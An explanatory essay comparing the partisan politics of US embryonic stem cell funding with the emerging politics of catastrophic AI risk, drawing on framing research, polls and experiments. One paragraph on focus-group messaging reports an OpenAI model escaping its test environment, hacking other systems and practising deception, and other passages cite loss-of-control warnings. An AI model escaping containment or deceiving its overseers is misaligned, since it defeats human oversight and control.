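# What the stem cell funding fights predict about how AI risk politics will polarize

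## The two disputes, and what it means for an issue to divide the parties

Embryonic stem cell research uses cells taken from human embryos a few days old. It became a political issue in the United States in 1998, when scientists first grew such cells in the laboratory. For more than a decade afterwards, presidents, members of Congress and candidates fought over whether the federal government should fund it. Catastrophic AI risk, the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, reached national politics much later. In both cases, most voters know little about the science and rely on others to tell them what is at stake. Stem cell research came to divide Democrats from Republicans. Whether AI risk will divide them in the same way is still open, and political scientists have some useful terms for studying the question.

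### Embryonic stem cells and federal money

Most cells in the body are specialized, so a liver cell does not turn into a brain cell. Stem cells have not yet specialized. They can copy themselves for a long time, and their descendants can become specialized cells. Adults have some stem cells, including those in bone marrow that make the different kinds of blood cell. The President's Council on Bioethics, an advisory body that George W. Bush created, explained in *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2004) why scientists wanted embryonic stem cells. Adult stem cells seemed mostly to produce the cell types of their own tissue, while cells from a very early embryo can give rise to all the main tissue types.

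Extracting embryonic stem cells destroys the embryo. Five to nine days after fertilization, an embryo is a ball of about 200 cells. The outer layer would form part of the placenta, and a clump inside, the inner cell mass, would become the body. Researchers remove the inner cell mass, and what remains cannot develop. The embryos come from fertility clinics, which often create more than a patient needs and freeze the rest. Researchers can grow the cells from one embryo into a cell line, then work on that line without using more embryos. In 2004 only a few lines existed, from few genetic backgrounds, so scientists wanted new ones. President Bush's 2001 decision to fund work only on existing lines, which his successor reversed, was based on the difference between using a line and making one.

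Scientists hoped to learn how cells specialize and what goes wrong in disease, and patients hoped for replacement tissue, for instance for a damaged pancreas or spinal cord. Some advocates made bold claims about how many people the research would help, and a few blamed its opponents in advance for the deaths of patients who would go untreated. Other scientists warned that progress would be very slow and that nobody could guarantee a cure. The Council thought no one could yet know which side was closer to the truth.

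The stem cell dispute was over federal money. Embryo research was legal in all but a few states, but in 1995 Congress added a rider to the yearly health spending bill, known as the Dickey Amendment, that forbids federal funding for research in which embryos are destroyed. Congress has renewed it year after year. The President's Council on Bioethics stressed that the rider leaves private work alone, and the University of Wisconsin team that first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998 used private money, largely from the Geron Corporation and the university's alumni foundation. Still, federal support for biomedical research came to more than $20 billion in 2003, so a refusal to fund was a serious matter for university scientists. Funding also had symbolic importance. Opponents did not want the government to approve, in their name, something they found abhorrent, and supporters found it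 just as wrong to withhold money from research that might save lives.

In 2007, groups in Japan and the United States announced a way to avoid using embryos. By introducing four genes, they had turned human skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. According to *Stem Cell Research Federal Research Funding and Oversight*, a Congressional Research Service report, opponents of embryo research argued that scientists should use these cells or adult stem cells, while many scientists wanted to continue research on every type.

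### Catastrophic AI risk

A few companies build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Some people fear that these systems could help someone kill on a huge scale, or could act against human interests in ways that people can no longer stop. Many of those giving this warning work in AI. AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which puts the danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects similar warnings from others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One came from the safety researcher Paul Christiano. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers,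 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

Others are unpersuaded. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon rejected Coxon's warning. Some sceptics think the technology will not become that dangerous, or that its makers will fix problems as they come up. Some suspect the companies of advertising their own power, a charge Coxon tried to head off by writing that the warning was not a marketing stunt. People therefore want different things from government. Some want it to test frontier models before release, some want it to require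 a licence to build or sell one, and some want a pause. Those who fear losing growth or ground to rival countries more than they fear the models want it to do nothing.

Both sides of the stem cell dispute agreed that taking the cells destroyed an embryo, but they disagreed about what an embryo is worth. The AI risk dispute is about whether AI could cause human extinction, which nearly everyone agrees would be terrible.

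### Frames, party cues and wedge issues

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations stand out and others recede. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote that a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. His best illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. Offered a program that would save 200 for certain, or one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, 72% chose the certain program. Other subjects read the same two options described by deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these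 subjects chose the certain option.

Moral framing presents an issue as a matter of right and wrong rather than costs and benefits, which makes a middle position hard to defend. Someone who thinks a practice costs too much may accept a limited version of it, but someone who thinks it is wrong may not.

Entman's example is a reason to read polls carefully. If one wording of a question gets 40% approval and another gets 60%, neither figure is the public's real opinion. Comparisons over time or between parties are reliable only when the wording stays the same.

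A party cue is a signal from party leaders that tells voters where their side stands. A voter who has never thought about cell lines can still notice that a president they trust opposes paying for them. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments on when cues work. Giving people information about the policy weakened the cue's influence, but getting them to think harder did not by itself. If that holds generally, cues should be strong where voters have little policy information, which seems true of both stem cells and AI. Using a chatbot every day teaches a person very little about what a licensing bill would do.

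A wedge issue is one that a campaign raises because it splits the other party's voters. Stem cell research was one in 2004. *The Persuadable Voter*, a book on wedge issues by the political scientists Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields, opens with Ronald Reagan Jr., son of the Republican president, telling that year's Democratic convention about the benefits of the research. A review at Good Authority explains that the speech was aimed at the many Republicans who agreed with it. The Harvard Gazette (2008) reported that George W. Bush and John Kerry each used hot-button issues to draw away the other's supporters. How well this worked is less clear. Hillygus and Shields found that voters who disagreed with their own party on an important issue were more likely to defect, but the reviewer pointed out that 93% of Republicans still voted for Bush in 2004 and 89% of Democrats for Kerry.

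A wedge issue works only when a party's voters disagree about it. Once nearly all of them hold the party's view, the other party has few voters to win over, so a successful wedge issue is a sign that voters have not yet divided along party lines.

### Sorting and polarization

If 60 of 100 Democrats and 60 of 100 Republicans support a policy, overall support is 60%, and the party gap, meaning the percentage of Democrats who hold a view minus the percentage of Republicans who hold it, is zero. If support later rises to 75 among the Democrats and falls to 45 among the Republicans, overall support is still 60%, but the party gap is 30 points. This is party sorting, in which voters' views on an issue come to match their party, even if overall opinion does not change.

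Those numbers could arise in several ways. Perhaps 15 Democrats came to support the policy while 15 Republicans turned against it. Or perhaps nobody changed their opinion, but 15 Republican supporters became Democrats and 15 Democratic opponents became Republicans. Older voters can also die and be replaced by younger ones whose views better match their party. On most issues, researchers find that people more often change their opinions to fit their party than change parties to fit their opinions, though one study of abortion found the opposite.

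Polarization means opinions moving toward the extremes. Suppose all 200 people in the example began with mild views and half of them, split equally between the parties, came to hold their views strongly. Opinion would have polarized, but the party gap would still be zero. Morris Fiorina, a political scientist at Stanford, uses an invented electorate of 300 people to distinguish polarization from sorting in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*.

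| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives |
| Polarization only | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives |
| Sorting only | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives |
| Both | 150 liberals | none | 150 conservatives |

In the second row the middle is gone, but 30% of each party still belongs to the ideological minority, as at the start. In the third the middle is as large as ever but belongs to neither party. Fiorina thinks the third row is roughly what has happened to the American public since the 1970s. Matthew Levendusky's *The Partisan Sort* (2009) similarly concluded that as leaders made the differences between the parties clearer, voters brought their party and ideology into line, mostly without becoming more extreme.

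Government Executive's *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* (2013) disputes this. It argues that survey data show sorting and polarization to be "two sides of the same phenomenon", with Americans becoming more polarized as they became better sorted. Fiorina's table shows that either can happen without the other, but it doesn't show what did happen. Even some of the work that Fiorina cites in support finds that sorting was dominant between 1976 and 2004 but that the two were about equally important in 2008.

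Part of the trouble is that polls asking whether people favour or oppose something can show a good deal about sorting but almost nothing about polarization. *Americans have not become more politically polarized* (Fiorina 2014) describes a voter who leans 65% to the liberal side on each of ten either-or questions. That voter gives ten liberal answers and lands at the far left of the scale, though none of the ten opinions is extreme.

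There is more agreement on the order in which people sort. Fiorina's review of the research finds that politicians and activists sort first and the attentive public follows, and that ordinary party supporters never become as well sorted as the activists. Abortion is the clearest case. Delegates to the two parties' conventions had begun to diverge before *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, but Democrats and Republicans among the public began to separate only after 1992, and average opinion hardly moved in four decades.

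### The pattern, and what would count as AI following it

In rough outline, advocates and politicians argued the stem cell dispute in moral terms, and voters then sorted by party. With no new law to settle the issue, presidents made executive compromises, which their successors undid. The politics of AI risk could follow some or all of this pattern.

On the first step, AI would be following stem cells if leaders of one party came to describe building advanced AI, or restraining it, as simply wrong, and leaders of the other party responded with moral claims of their own. Alarming language is not enough, because a warning that AI may kill people is a claim about consequences, which a politician can weigh against jobs or medical advances. Moral language that appears equally in both parties would be evidence that AI is not following stem cells.

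Evidence for the second step has to be a party gap that widens over several polls with the same question. A single poll is weak evidence, because in a random sample of 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans with support near 60%, chance alone can produce a gap of about six points. The gap has to change by nearly nine points between two such polls before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If both parties grow more worried together, opinion has changed but the parties have not moved apart. Voters divided slowly over abortion, which makes this step hard to test, because a small gap today could come before a large one. It therefore helps to check whether the leaders have divided as well. If they have not, voters have no cue to follow, and a small gap is some evidence that the pattern has not begun.

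We would see the third step if AI rules rested on a president's order and disappeared under a successor from the other party. A statute that survived a change of administration would break the pattern. When a president revises their own order, it shows only that such policies are easy to change.

The two disputes also differ in who holds the technology. Many of the scientists who wanted to work on embryonic stem cells were at universities and depended on federal grants, so a deadlock in Washington kept money from them. Private companies hold frontier AI and pay for it themselves, so they can keep building if the parties deadlock over AI in the same way.

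## Moral arguments about embryos and about AI

Officials expected a moral fight over embryo research before anyone had grown a human embryonic stem cell. In 1994 a panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended federal funding for some work on human embryos. At a December meeting described in The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates*, the panel's chairman told the NIH director's advisers that the public knew little about human reproduction, and that this ignorance "invites exploitation by those who, for moral reasons, object to human embryo research". Several advisers worried that the incoming Republican majority in Congress would restrict the funding, and the next year Congress did so with the Dickey Amendment.

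### How stem cells became a moral story

Most newspaper readers encountered the argument much later. Nisbet, Brossard and Kroepsch (2003), in *Framing Science*, analysed how the New York Times and the Washington Post covered stem cells from 1975 to 2001. Until November 1998, when scientists announced the first human embryonic stem cell lines, reporters wrote about discoveries and explained the background. Over the next two years both sides gave reporters dramatic material. Opponents accused scientists of "playing God", invoked Frankenstein and Nazi experiments, and used words such as "murderous" and "gruesome". Supporters portrayed the opponents as religious zealots blocking progress. Even so, the subject drew little public attention until the summer of 2001, when President Bush was deciding whether to fund the research. That year reporters turned from technical matters to the ethics of the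 research and which side was winning.

The scientific breakthrough came in 1998 and the attention came in 2001, so the breakthrough alone cannot explain the attention. By 2001 the decision had moved from the NIH to the White House. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, explain why such a move matters. While an agency handles an issue, only a few officials, scientists and companies take part, and technical arguments persuade them. The losing side has a reason to bring in more people, and it can do so by describing the issue in moral or dramatic terms. In Congress or the White House, many more groups can join in, scientists have less authority, and ethical arguments often beat calculations of cost and benefit. Coverage also shifts to political reporters, who outnumber science writers, get more space, and like stories with two sides and a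 vote at the end. They still find ethics awkward to cover because they want to seem impartial, so editors leave much of it to the opinion pages.

Bush's decision suited political reporters. Nisbet, Brossard and Kroepsch noted that it came in his first six months in office, so reporters could present it as both a new president's first big test and a struggle with his conscience. Newsweek's cover of July 9 set "medical progress" against "pro-life politics". The Center for Genetics and Society's *Stem Cell Wars* argues that this simple contest left out nearly everyone else, including people who feared that cloning embryos for research would lead to cloned babies.

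Bush also used moral terms, saying he wanted to explore the promise of the research "without crossing a fundamental moral line". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, later pointed out that most of the press had ignored an NIH disclosure that only 23 cell lines might ever be available under his policy. The number mattered a great deal to scientists, but it was a technical fact, and by then reporters were covering a moral and political contest.

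### Both sides argued from harm

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, can be used to classify moral arguments. In this theory, moral judgments are quick gut reactions that come from five foundations: harm, fairness, group loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. Liberals rely mainly on harm and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five about equally. Concern with purity is one of the best predictors of opposition to stem cell research. This suggests that supporters of the research will talk about suffering and opponents about what is sacred.

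Clifford and Jerit (2013), in *How Words Do the Work of Politics*, tested this on 990 New York Times articles from 1999 to 2010. Their coders searched for moral words, most of them from a published dictionary. These included harm words such as "suffer", "protect" and "kill", purity words such as "sacred" and "defile", and general moral words such as "wrong" and "ethic". For each word, they recorded whether it pointed for or against the research, and whether the speaker accepted or rejected the thought behind it. Someone who says we have no duty to protect embryos, for example, uses the harm word "protect" to reject an opponent's argument. Two coders who worked separately on the same 3,192 words agreed on 98.75% of them.

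The table shows the words that each side used to make its own case, leaving out rejections.

| Kind of moral word | Supporters of the research | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 80% | 49% |
| Purity | 0% | 2.6% |
| General moral words | 20% | 48% |

Supporters used more harm words than opponents, as the theory predicts, but opponents hardly used purity words at all. To check whether the New York Times had filtered these out, Clifford and Jerit sampled 30 weeks of the more conservative Washington Times, and purity words were rare there too. Both sides' main arguments were about harm, but to different victims. Opponents argued that an embryo is a potential human being and that nobody should destroy it, while supporters argued that cures would spare sick people from suffering.

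Supporters also claimed a moral duty. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* (Nisbet and Markowitz, 2014) describes advocates who said it was "pro-life to be pro-research" and who spoke of scientists racing to find a cure. Newspapers and television quoted many more of these advocates than opponents. Both sides therefore made moral arguments, although journalists often described the dispute as one between morality and practicality.

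Clifford and Jerit found about one endorsement of a moral argument in the newspaper in weeks when the president, Congress and senior officials were not acting on stem cell research, and 12 in weeks when any of them were. Part of the difference comes from the larger number of articles in active weeks, but the number of moral words per article also rose. This fits the explanation that politicians and campaigners, as well as scientific events, drive moral argument.

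When opponents used more moral words, supporters used more harm words two weeks later. After supporters used more harm words, opponents also used more during the first half of the period, but fewer during the second. Clifford and Jerit suspect that opponents were giving up on an argument they were losing.

### Whether the words changed opinions

To see whether the public was paying attention, Clifford and Jerit combined their word counts with seven surveys that the Pew Research Center ran between 2002 and 2009. Pew had asked people whether it was more important to conduct research that might produce new cures or to avoid destroying the potential life of embryos. Each survey took days or weeks, so people who answered the same survey could have seen quite different news. For each person, Clifford and Jerit counted the moral words that the New York Times had printed in the previous seven days.

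For a week without any moral words, the model gave a 67% chance that a respondent would put cures first. The chance was 77% with ten moral words from supporters and none from opponents, 62% with ten from opponents and none from supporters, and 73% with ten from each side. The increase when both sides used ten suggests that supporters had the more persuasive case.

These figures are estimates from observational data. Weeks with more moral language were often the ones in which Congress voted or the president gave a speech, and the event itself may have influenced people. The estimates also use one newspaper, the Times, as a stand-in for the news as a whole, though most of those surveyed probably did not read it. The number of stem cell articles in USA Today rose and fell closely with the number in the Times, but the two papers may not have used the same words. Finally, the estimates combine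 everyone surveyed, so they cannot show whether moral language pushed Democrats and Republicans apart.

A second study, *Moral Concerns and Policy Attitudes* (Clifford, Jerit and colleagues, 2015), comes closer to explaining how the language might work. According to moral foundations theory, a moral intuition leads automatically to an opinion. Clifford, Jerit and colleagues suspected that people often need politicians to make the connection for them, because concern about harm could lead a person to protect embryos or to help patients. They used answers from 13,332 visitors to the website Your Morals, who had filled in a questionnaire on the five foundations and said whether the federal government should fund research on newly created embryonic cell lines.

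Among visitors who were very interested in politics, people at the 75th percentile of concern about harm were 19 points more likely to support funding than people at the 25th. The difference was four points among the somewhat interested, and there was no reliable difference among the uninterested. The politically interested had probably heard the most debate, so it seems that years of talk about suffering patients had taught them to connect concern about harm with support for funding. Concern about purity did not matter more among the politically interested, as it should have if they simply connected all of their moral views to policy.

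The visitors were volunteers, 71% of them were liberal, and about half never went to church, so the study is a poor guide to the conservatives who opposed the research. It still suggests that better messages may not settle a dispute. In the laboratory, researchers have brought liberals and conservatives together on the environment by talking about purity rather than harm. But in the stem cell debate, where politicians on both sides chose their own words, Clifford and colleagues found that supporters' arguments did not persuade people with little concern for harm, however often those arguments were repeated.

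Fahmy, Wanta and Relly (2010), in *President's power to frame stem cell views limited*, studied whether Bush's language shaped opinion in the three years before his first veto in 2006. They concluded that the idea that a president leads the press and the press leads the public had failed. *President had limited framing power in stem cell debate* (2013), a summary from AEJMC, an association of journalism scholars, reports that most of the 200 newspaper articles in the study were positive about the research. Bush's main objection was ethical, yet only 5.5% of the articles concentrated on ethics. The more he criticized the research, the more supporters reporters quoted, because they wanted to give both sides.

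The 5.5% is compatible with the many moral words that Clifford and Jerit counted, because the two studies measured different things. An article about a possible diabetes treatment can use many words like "save" and "suffering" without discussing ethics. Readers could absorb the supporters' moral case from ordinary medical news, while the opponents' case depended on a reporter choosing to write about the status of embryos.

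Bush failed to win over the press or the public as a whole, but his words may still have influenced Republican voters by signalling their party's position. If Republicans moved towards him while Democrats moved away, average opinion could have stayed the same or even turned against him.

Experiments on single news stories have had small and inconsistent results. *Beliefs about science and news frames in audience evaluations* reports an experiment in which people read stories about embryonic or adult stem cells, framed as either scientific progress or political conflict. The framing did not change how credible or useful people thought the research was, but their ethical ratings of embryonic and adult research differed greatly only among readers of the conflict version. In a companion experiment, *The Influence of News Frames and Science Background on Attributions*, framing had no effect on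 ethical ratings, which depended instead on whether the participant was studying science.

A single story does so little partly because people bring existing beliefs to it. Nisbet and Markowitz pooled eight national surveys from 2002 to 2010, with 8,015 respondents, and measured people's optimism about what science will bring and their worry that science changes life too fast and conflicts with traditional values. These two beliefs predicted support for embryonic stem cell research better than party did. When they sorted people into four groups by their beliefs about science, each group contained roughly equal shares of Democrats and Republicans. So the moral argument itself did not have to divide the parties. Both sides had developed their frames by 2001, but party became a strong predictor of opinion only around the 2004 campaign.

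### The moral arguments about AI

Disputes about science tend to reuse the same few frames. In *A typology of frames specific to science-related issues*, Nisbet and Scheufele list several, including social progress, economic competitiveness, crossing moral boundaries, scientific uncertainty, and Frankenstein's monster escaping its maker. All of these have appeared in debates about AI.

Warnings of extinction, such as the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 and Jacob Coxon's warning of September 2026, come closest to the Frankenstein frame. They become moral claims when the speaker adds, as some campaigners do, that companies have no right to run the risk.

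A second frame concerns children. In late August 2025 newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blamed his conversations with ChatGPT. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that hardly anyone had searched online for "AI regulation" until those stories appeared, despite years of public warnings about extinction. Conservatives as well as liberals have taken up the subject. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, reported in *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* that 48% of surveyed voters rejected the idea that chatbots can be good friends for children and 8% accepted it. The rest were unsure or did not know what AI companions were.

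The argument from human dignity is the closest equivalent in the AI debate to the old charge of "playing God." *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) explains why people feel dehumanized when a machine makes a decision that they think needs a conscience. A judge sentencing someone feels the weight of the choice and so thinks harder about it. A program feels nothing, and the people who run it can use it to escape guilt. Better accuracy would not answer this objection, because it does not depend on the machine making mistakes.

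Churches have made the dignity argument most fully. In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, resolved that human worth comes from being made in God's image and that dignity must be central to any rules for AI. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI, which warned against treating something people have made as a substitute for God. *Antiqua et Nova* also said that the possible threat of AI weapons to humanity's survival deserved serious attention, but it welcomed scientific progress in general and did not call for an end to AI research.

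The Catholic Church and the Southern Baptists both opposed embryonic stem cell research, so the people making these statements have experience turning a moral objection into a political one. They can also reach voters without a party's help. *Voting on Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Stadelmann and Torgler, 2017) examines a 2004 Swiss referendum on a law allowing such research. Members of parliament voted almost entirely along party lines. Among ordinary voters, those who seldom or never went to church were more than 15 percentage points more likely to accept the law than those who went often. Being Catholic made no measurable difference. Attendance mattered, and it is how people hear what their church thinks.

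Those who want fewer limits on AI have their own arguments, including one about China and one about freedom. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and included a section on countering Chinese influence over international rules. A government can use the China argument whether or not it persuades the public, so polls on how much China worries voters have to be read separately. Vice President JD Vance made the freedom argument at a Paris summit in February 2025, where he warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off and promised that American AI would not become a tool of censorship.

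The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that developing AI is a moral obligation to our children and to the future. In another essay that year, he called deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody slowed it down, "a form of murder". Some supporters of stem cell research had blamed its opponents for deaths in much the same way. Supporters of a technology can make moral arguments as well as its opponents because frames are what Nisbet and Huge call "valence neutral", meaning that either side can use them. Their example is genetically modified crops. Opponents said that growing them was "playing God in the Garden", and supporters said it was a duty to the hungry.

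The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 32% of voters agreed with Andreessen's claim of a moral obligation, while 31% disagreed and more than a third had no clear view. One of the two most popular statements tested was that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" and helps to install a rich elite, a claim that could come from the left or the right.

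### Experiments with AI messages

Several groups have tested which arguments about AI move people. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to get people involved, while the message about the risk of human extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers give three reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to care about something that resembles nothing in their own lives.

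They anticipate the objection that a nuclear war would also be an unprecedented catastrophe, and yet the television film *The Day After* moved American opinion in 1983. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, but it implies that the extinction message could become more effective once people had seen something like a small version of the danger. The authors work for organisations that want the public to demand regulation, so they had a practical reason to look for whatever worked best. A message that recruits few activists might still change what people think.

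Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups, held in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions from moment to moment. One story in favour of safety rules worked with all four groups. It began with present problems, such as lost jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and practised deception, and ended with catastrophe. Perhaps the order matters because listeners who have just heard about a real escape can compare a future one with it.

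Focus groups are small and their members aren't chosen at random, so these results show that such a story can appeal to both sides, but not how many people it would win over. The groups also heard no opposing arguments. Stem cell opponents and supporters, too, had arguments that sounded good when heard alone. The test in politics is whether the story still appeals to people after a party leader they trust calls it a scare.

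The largest experiment did include opposing arguments. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some respondents, chosen at random, read one of three made-up political statements about AI and automation, and the others formed a control group. The optimistic statement promised growth and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs, and the balanced one combined the two. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, and they could offer to sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

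| Statement read | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share raising job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | down 2.6 points | down 2.9 points |
| Balanced | up 4.0 points | up 5.5 points |
| Pessimistic | up 6.7 points | up 12.1 points |

The statements changed what people wanted from politicians in the expected direction. In the control group, 64% already wanted intervention. But reading a statement did not make people more willing to act, and the optimistic and balanced statements lowered the share willing to sign a petition by about three percentage points. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% went to the website and did so. Just over half of those who signed chose the balanced petition.

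The statements reduced polarization, the opposite of what a comparison with stem cells would suggest. People who started with a good opinion of the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and people who started with a bad opinion responded more to the optimistic one. Support for the petitions at both extremes fell. Battiston and colleagues think this may help explain why politicians have been slow to take up the issue, since parties look for subjects that divide people.

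This is good evidence that many people were still making up their minds in 2024, but it is a limited guide to the politics of catastrophic risk for two reasons. First, the statements were about jobs, and arguments about jobs invite people to weigh gains against losses. Other framing experiments have also tested more immediate issues. For instance, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told 2,142 Americans that AI was either good or bad for the environment. Second, the politicians in the jobs experiment were fictitious, so their statements carried no party cue. In the stem cell case, party cues seem to have polarized opinion when moral arguments alone had not. Researchers need to run an experiment in which real Democratic and Republican leaders make opposite moral claims about catastrophic AI risk, and measure the effect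 separately in each party.

### Whether AI risk has anything like the embryo

Opponents of embryonic stem cell research objected to destroying embryos, and for them no promised cure could make up for it. Clifford and Jerit cite psychological research in which people react with outrage when someone proposes weighing a moral consideration against a practical one. An opponent might have accepted research on existing cell lines, because the embryos were already dead, but could not have agreed to destroy more embryos for a treatment. The abortion dispute had already prepared people to think this way. *Abortion Rhetoric in American News Coverage of the Human Cloning Debate* describes how abortion became a central theme even in the argument over cloning.

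Human survival is the obvious candidate for a similar moral dispute over AI, but both sides value it, whereas only one side of the stem cell dispute thought that an embryo had the moral standing of a person. People who want to build AI faster say that extinction is very unlikely, or that a rival country would build it anyway. A person can change their mind about a probability when the evidence changes, without giving up any principle.

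Compromise would be harder if people argued that no company may gamble with the lives of everyone on earth, however good the odds, because nobody has agreed to the bet. On this view, cutting the risk from 10% to 1% would not make it acceptable. If a party adopted this position, AI politics would have an equivalent of the objection to destroying embryos. But each new cell line certainly destroyed an embryo, whereas each new AI model only might cause a catastrophe. A principle against imposing any risk at all would also rule out much of ordinary life, so its defenders would have to say how much risk is too much, which would leave room for bargaining again.

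Children and human dignity are more likely subjects of outrage. Few politicians would publicly argue that a product's usefulness justifies some number of teenage suicides. But legislators can address these harms without stopping the technology's development. They can keep chatbots away from children, or forbid machines to decide whom to kill, and still let companies build more powerful models. Stem cell researchers had no comparable way to avoid using embryos until 2007, when scientists learned to make similar cells from skin. Moral anger about children and human dignity may therefore produce laws without a fight over whether frontier AI should exist. It could also draw attention away from catastrophic risk, though Engagious's results suggest that for some listeners, concern about the nearer harms leads to concern about the larger ones.

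AI risk does not yet have an equivalent of the embryo, which makes a conflict like the one over stem cells less likely. It is also fairly clear that liberals and conservatives describe AI in similar language. Engagious found one story that worked with both, and a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that between 84% and 87% of Republicans, of Democrats and of independents saw AI as a risk to society. But this similarity is not a reason to expect less conflict. Both sides of the stem cell dispute also spoke mostly of harm, and this did nothing to hold the parties together because they were talking about different victims.

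Liberals and conservatives who worry about AI now mostly name the same victims, children and workers. That agreement would matter less if politicians began to speak for other groups, such as soldiers who might face a better-armed China, or the people Andreessen already writes about, who will die because AI came too late. The parties could then split over whether to defend people AI might kill or people it might save, with both arguing from harm, as they did over stem cells.

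## How opinion on stem cells came to divide by party

Every May since 2002, Gallup has asked Americans whether medical research using stem cells from human embryos is morally acceptable or morally wrong. In the first year, 54% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans called it acceptable (Gallup, 2005), even though newspapers had covered the moral argument over embryos heavily the summer before and President Bush had already announced his funding policy. The gap between the parties grew from two points to 23 by May 2005, and in 2026 it was still at least that wide.

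### Before the parties divided

Republican voters had no clear lead to follow in 2001, because some Republican leaders supported federal funding while others sided with the religious groups that opposed it. Nisbet and Markowitz describe earlier analyses of national surveys from 2001, 2002 and 2003. In these analyses, party had no statistically significant effect on support for funding among people who were alike in religion, education and other traits. Religion had the strongest influence.

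In a March 2002 Pew poll that asked people to choose between new cures and protecting embryos, religious attendance divided opinion more than party did (Pew Research Center, 2005). Among people who seldom or never attended religious services, 58% put research first, compared with 28% of those who went at least weekly, a gap of 30 points. The gap between Democrats (45%) and Republicans (38%) was seven points. Independents, at 49%, favoured the research more than Democrats did.

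Churchgoing could explain much of the small gap that did exist. Gallup's *Americans, Including Catholics, Say Birth Control Is Morally OK* (2012) reported that 42% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats went to church weekly. If the parties differed by about as much in 2002, attendance alone would have produced a party gap of three or four points.

Many Americans had not thought much about stem cell research. In July 2001, according to Gallup's *Stem Cell Research*, 32% were not following the funding debate at all, and 9% were following it very closely. In the days after Bush's speech that August, 60% approved of his decision to fund work on existing cell lines only. Yet a few years later, according to Gallup's *Stem Cell Veto Contrary to Public Opinion*, a majority also backed California's plan to spend $3 billion on stem cell research, including embryonic work. People who approve of both a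 tight limit and a large expansion probably don't hold a firm view of either.

Matthew Nisbet reviewed more than 150 stem cell polls around the time of Ronald Reagan's death in June 2004. ScienceBlog quoted him after Reagan's death as saying that the public was "probably open to the appeals of both advocates and opponents".

### The 2004 campaign

Democratic strategists saw stem cells as a good wedge issue for winning over moderate Republicans and people only loosely attached to the party, because Republicans were divided on it. In March 2002, moderate and liberal Republicans put research ahead of protecting embryos by 48% to 38%, while conservative Republicans put protecting embryos first by 54% to 32%.

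Voters soon learned where the candidates stood, but not much about the science. Researchers at Stony Brook University interviewed 425 registered voters in the second half of September 2004 and again in mid-October, just after a presidential debate. The share who knew that John Kerry favoured federal funding for research that destroys embryos rose from 43% to 68%, and the share who knew that Bush opposed it rose from 58% to 68%. Nisbet and Markowitz note that even among people who said they were interested in the stem cell debate, few knew that scientists had been using adult stem cells for years, or that fewer than 100 embryonic lines qualified for federal money.

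The Pew Research Center repeated its question in December 2004, a month after the election. Support had risen in every group, but by very different amounts.

| Share saying research matters more than protecting embryos | March 2002 | December 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 38% | 45% | +7 |
| Independents | 49% | 58% | +9 |
| Democrats | 45% | 68% | +23 |
| Conservative and moderate Democrats | 43% | 60% | +17 |
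| Liberal Democrats | 55% | 85% | +30 |
| All adults | 43% | 56% | +13 |

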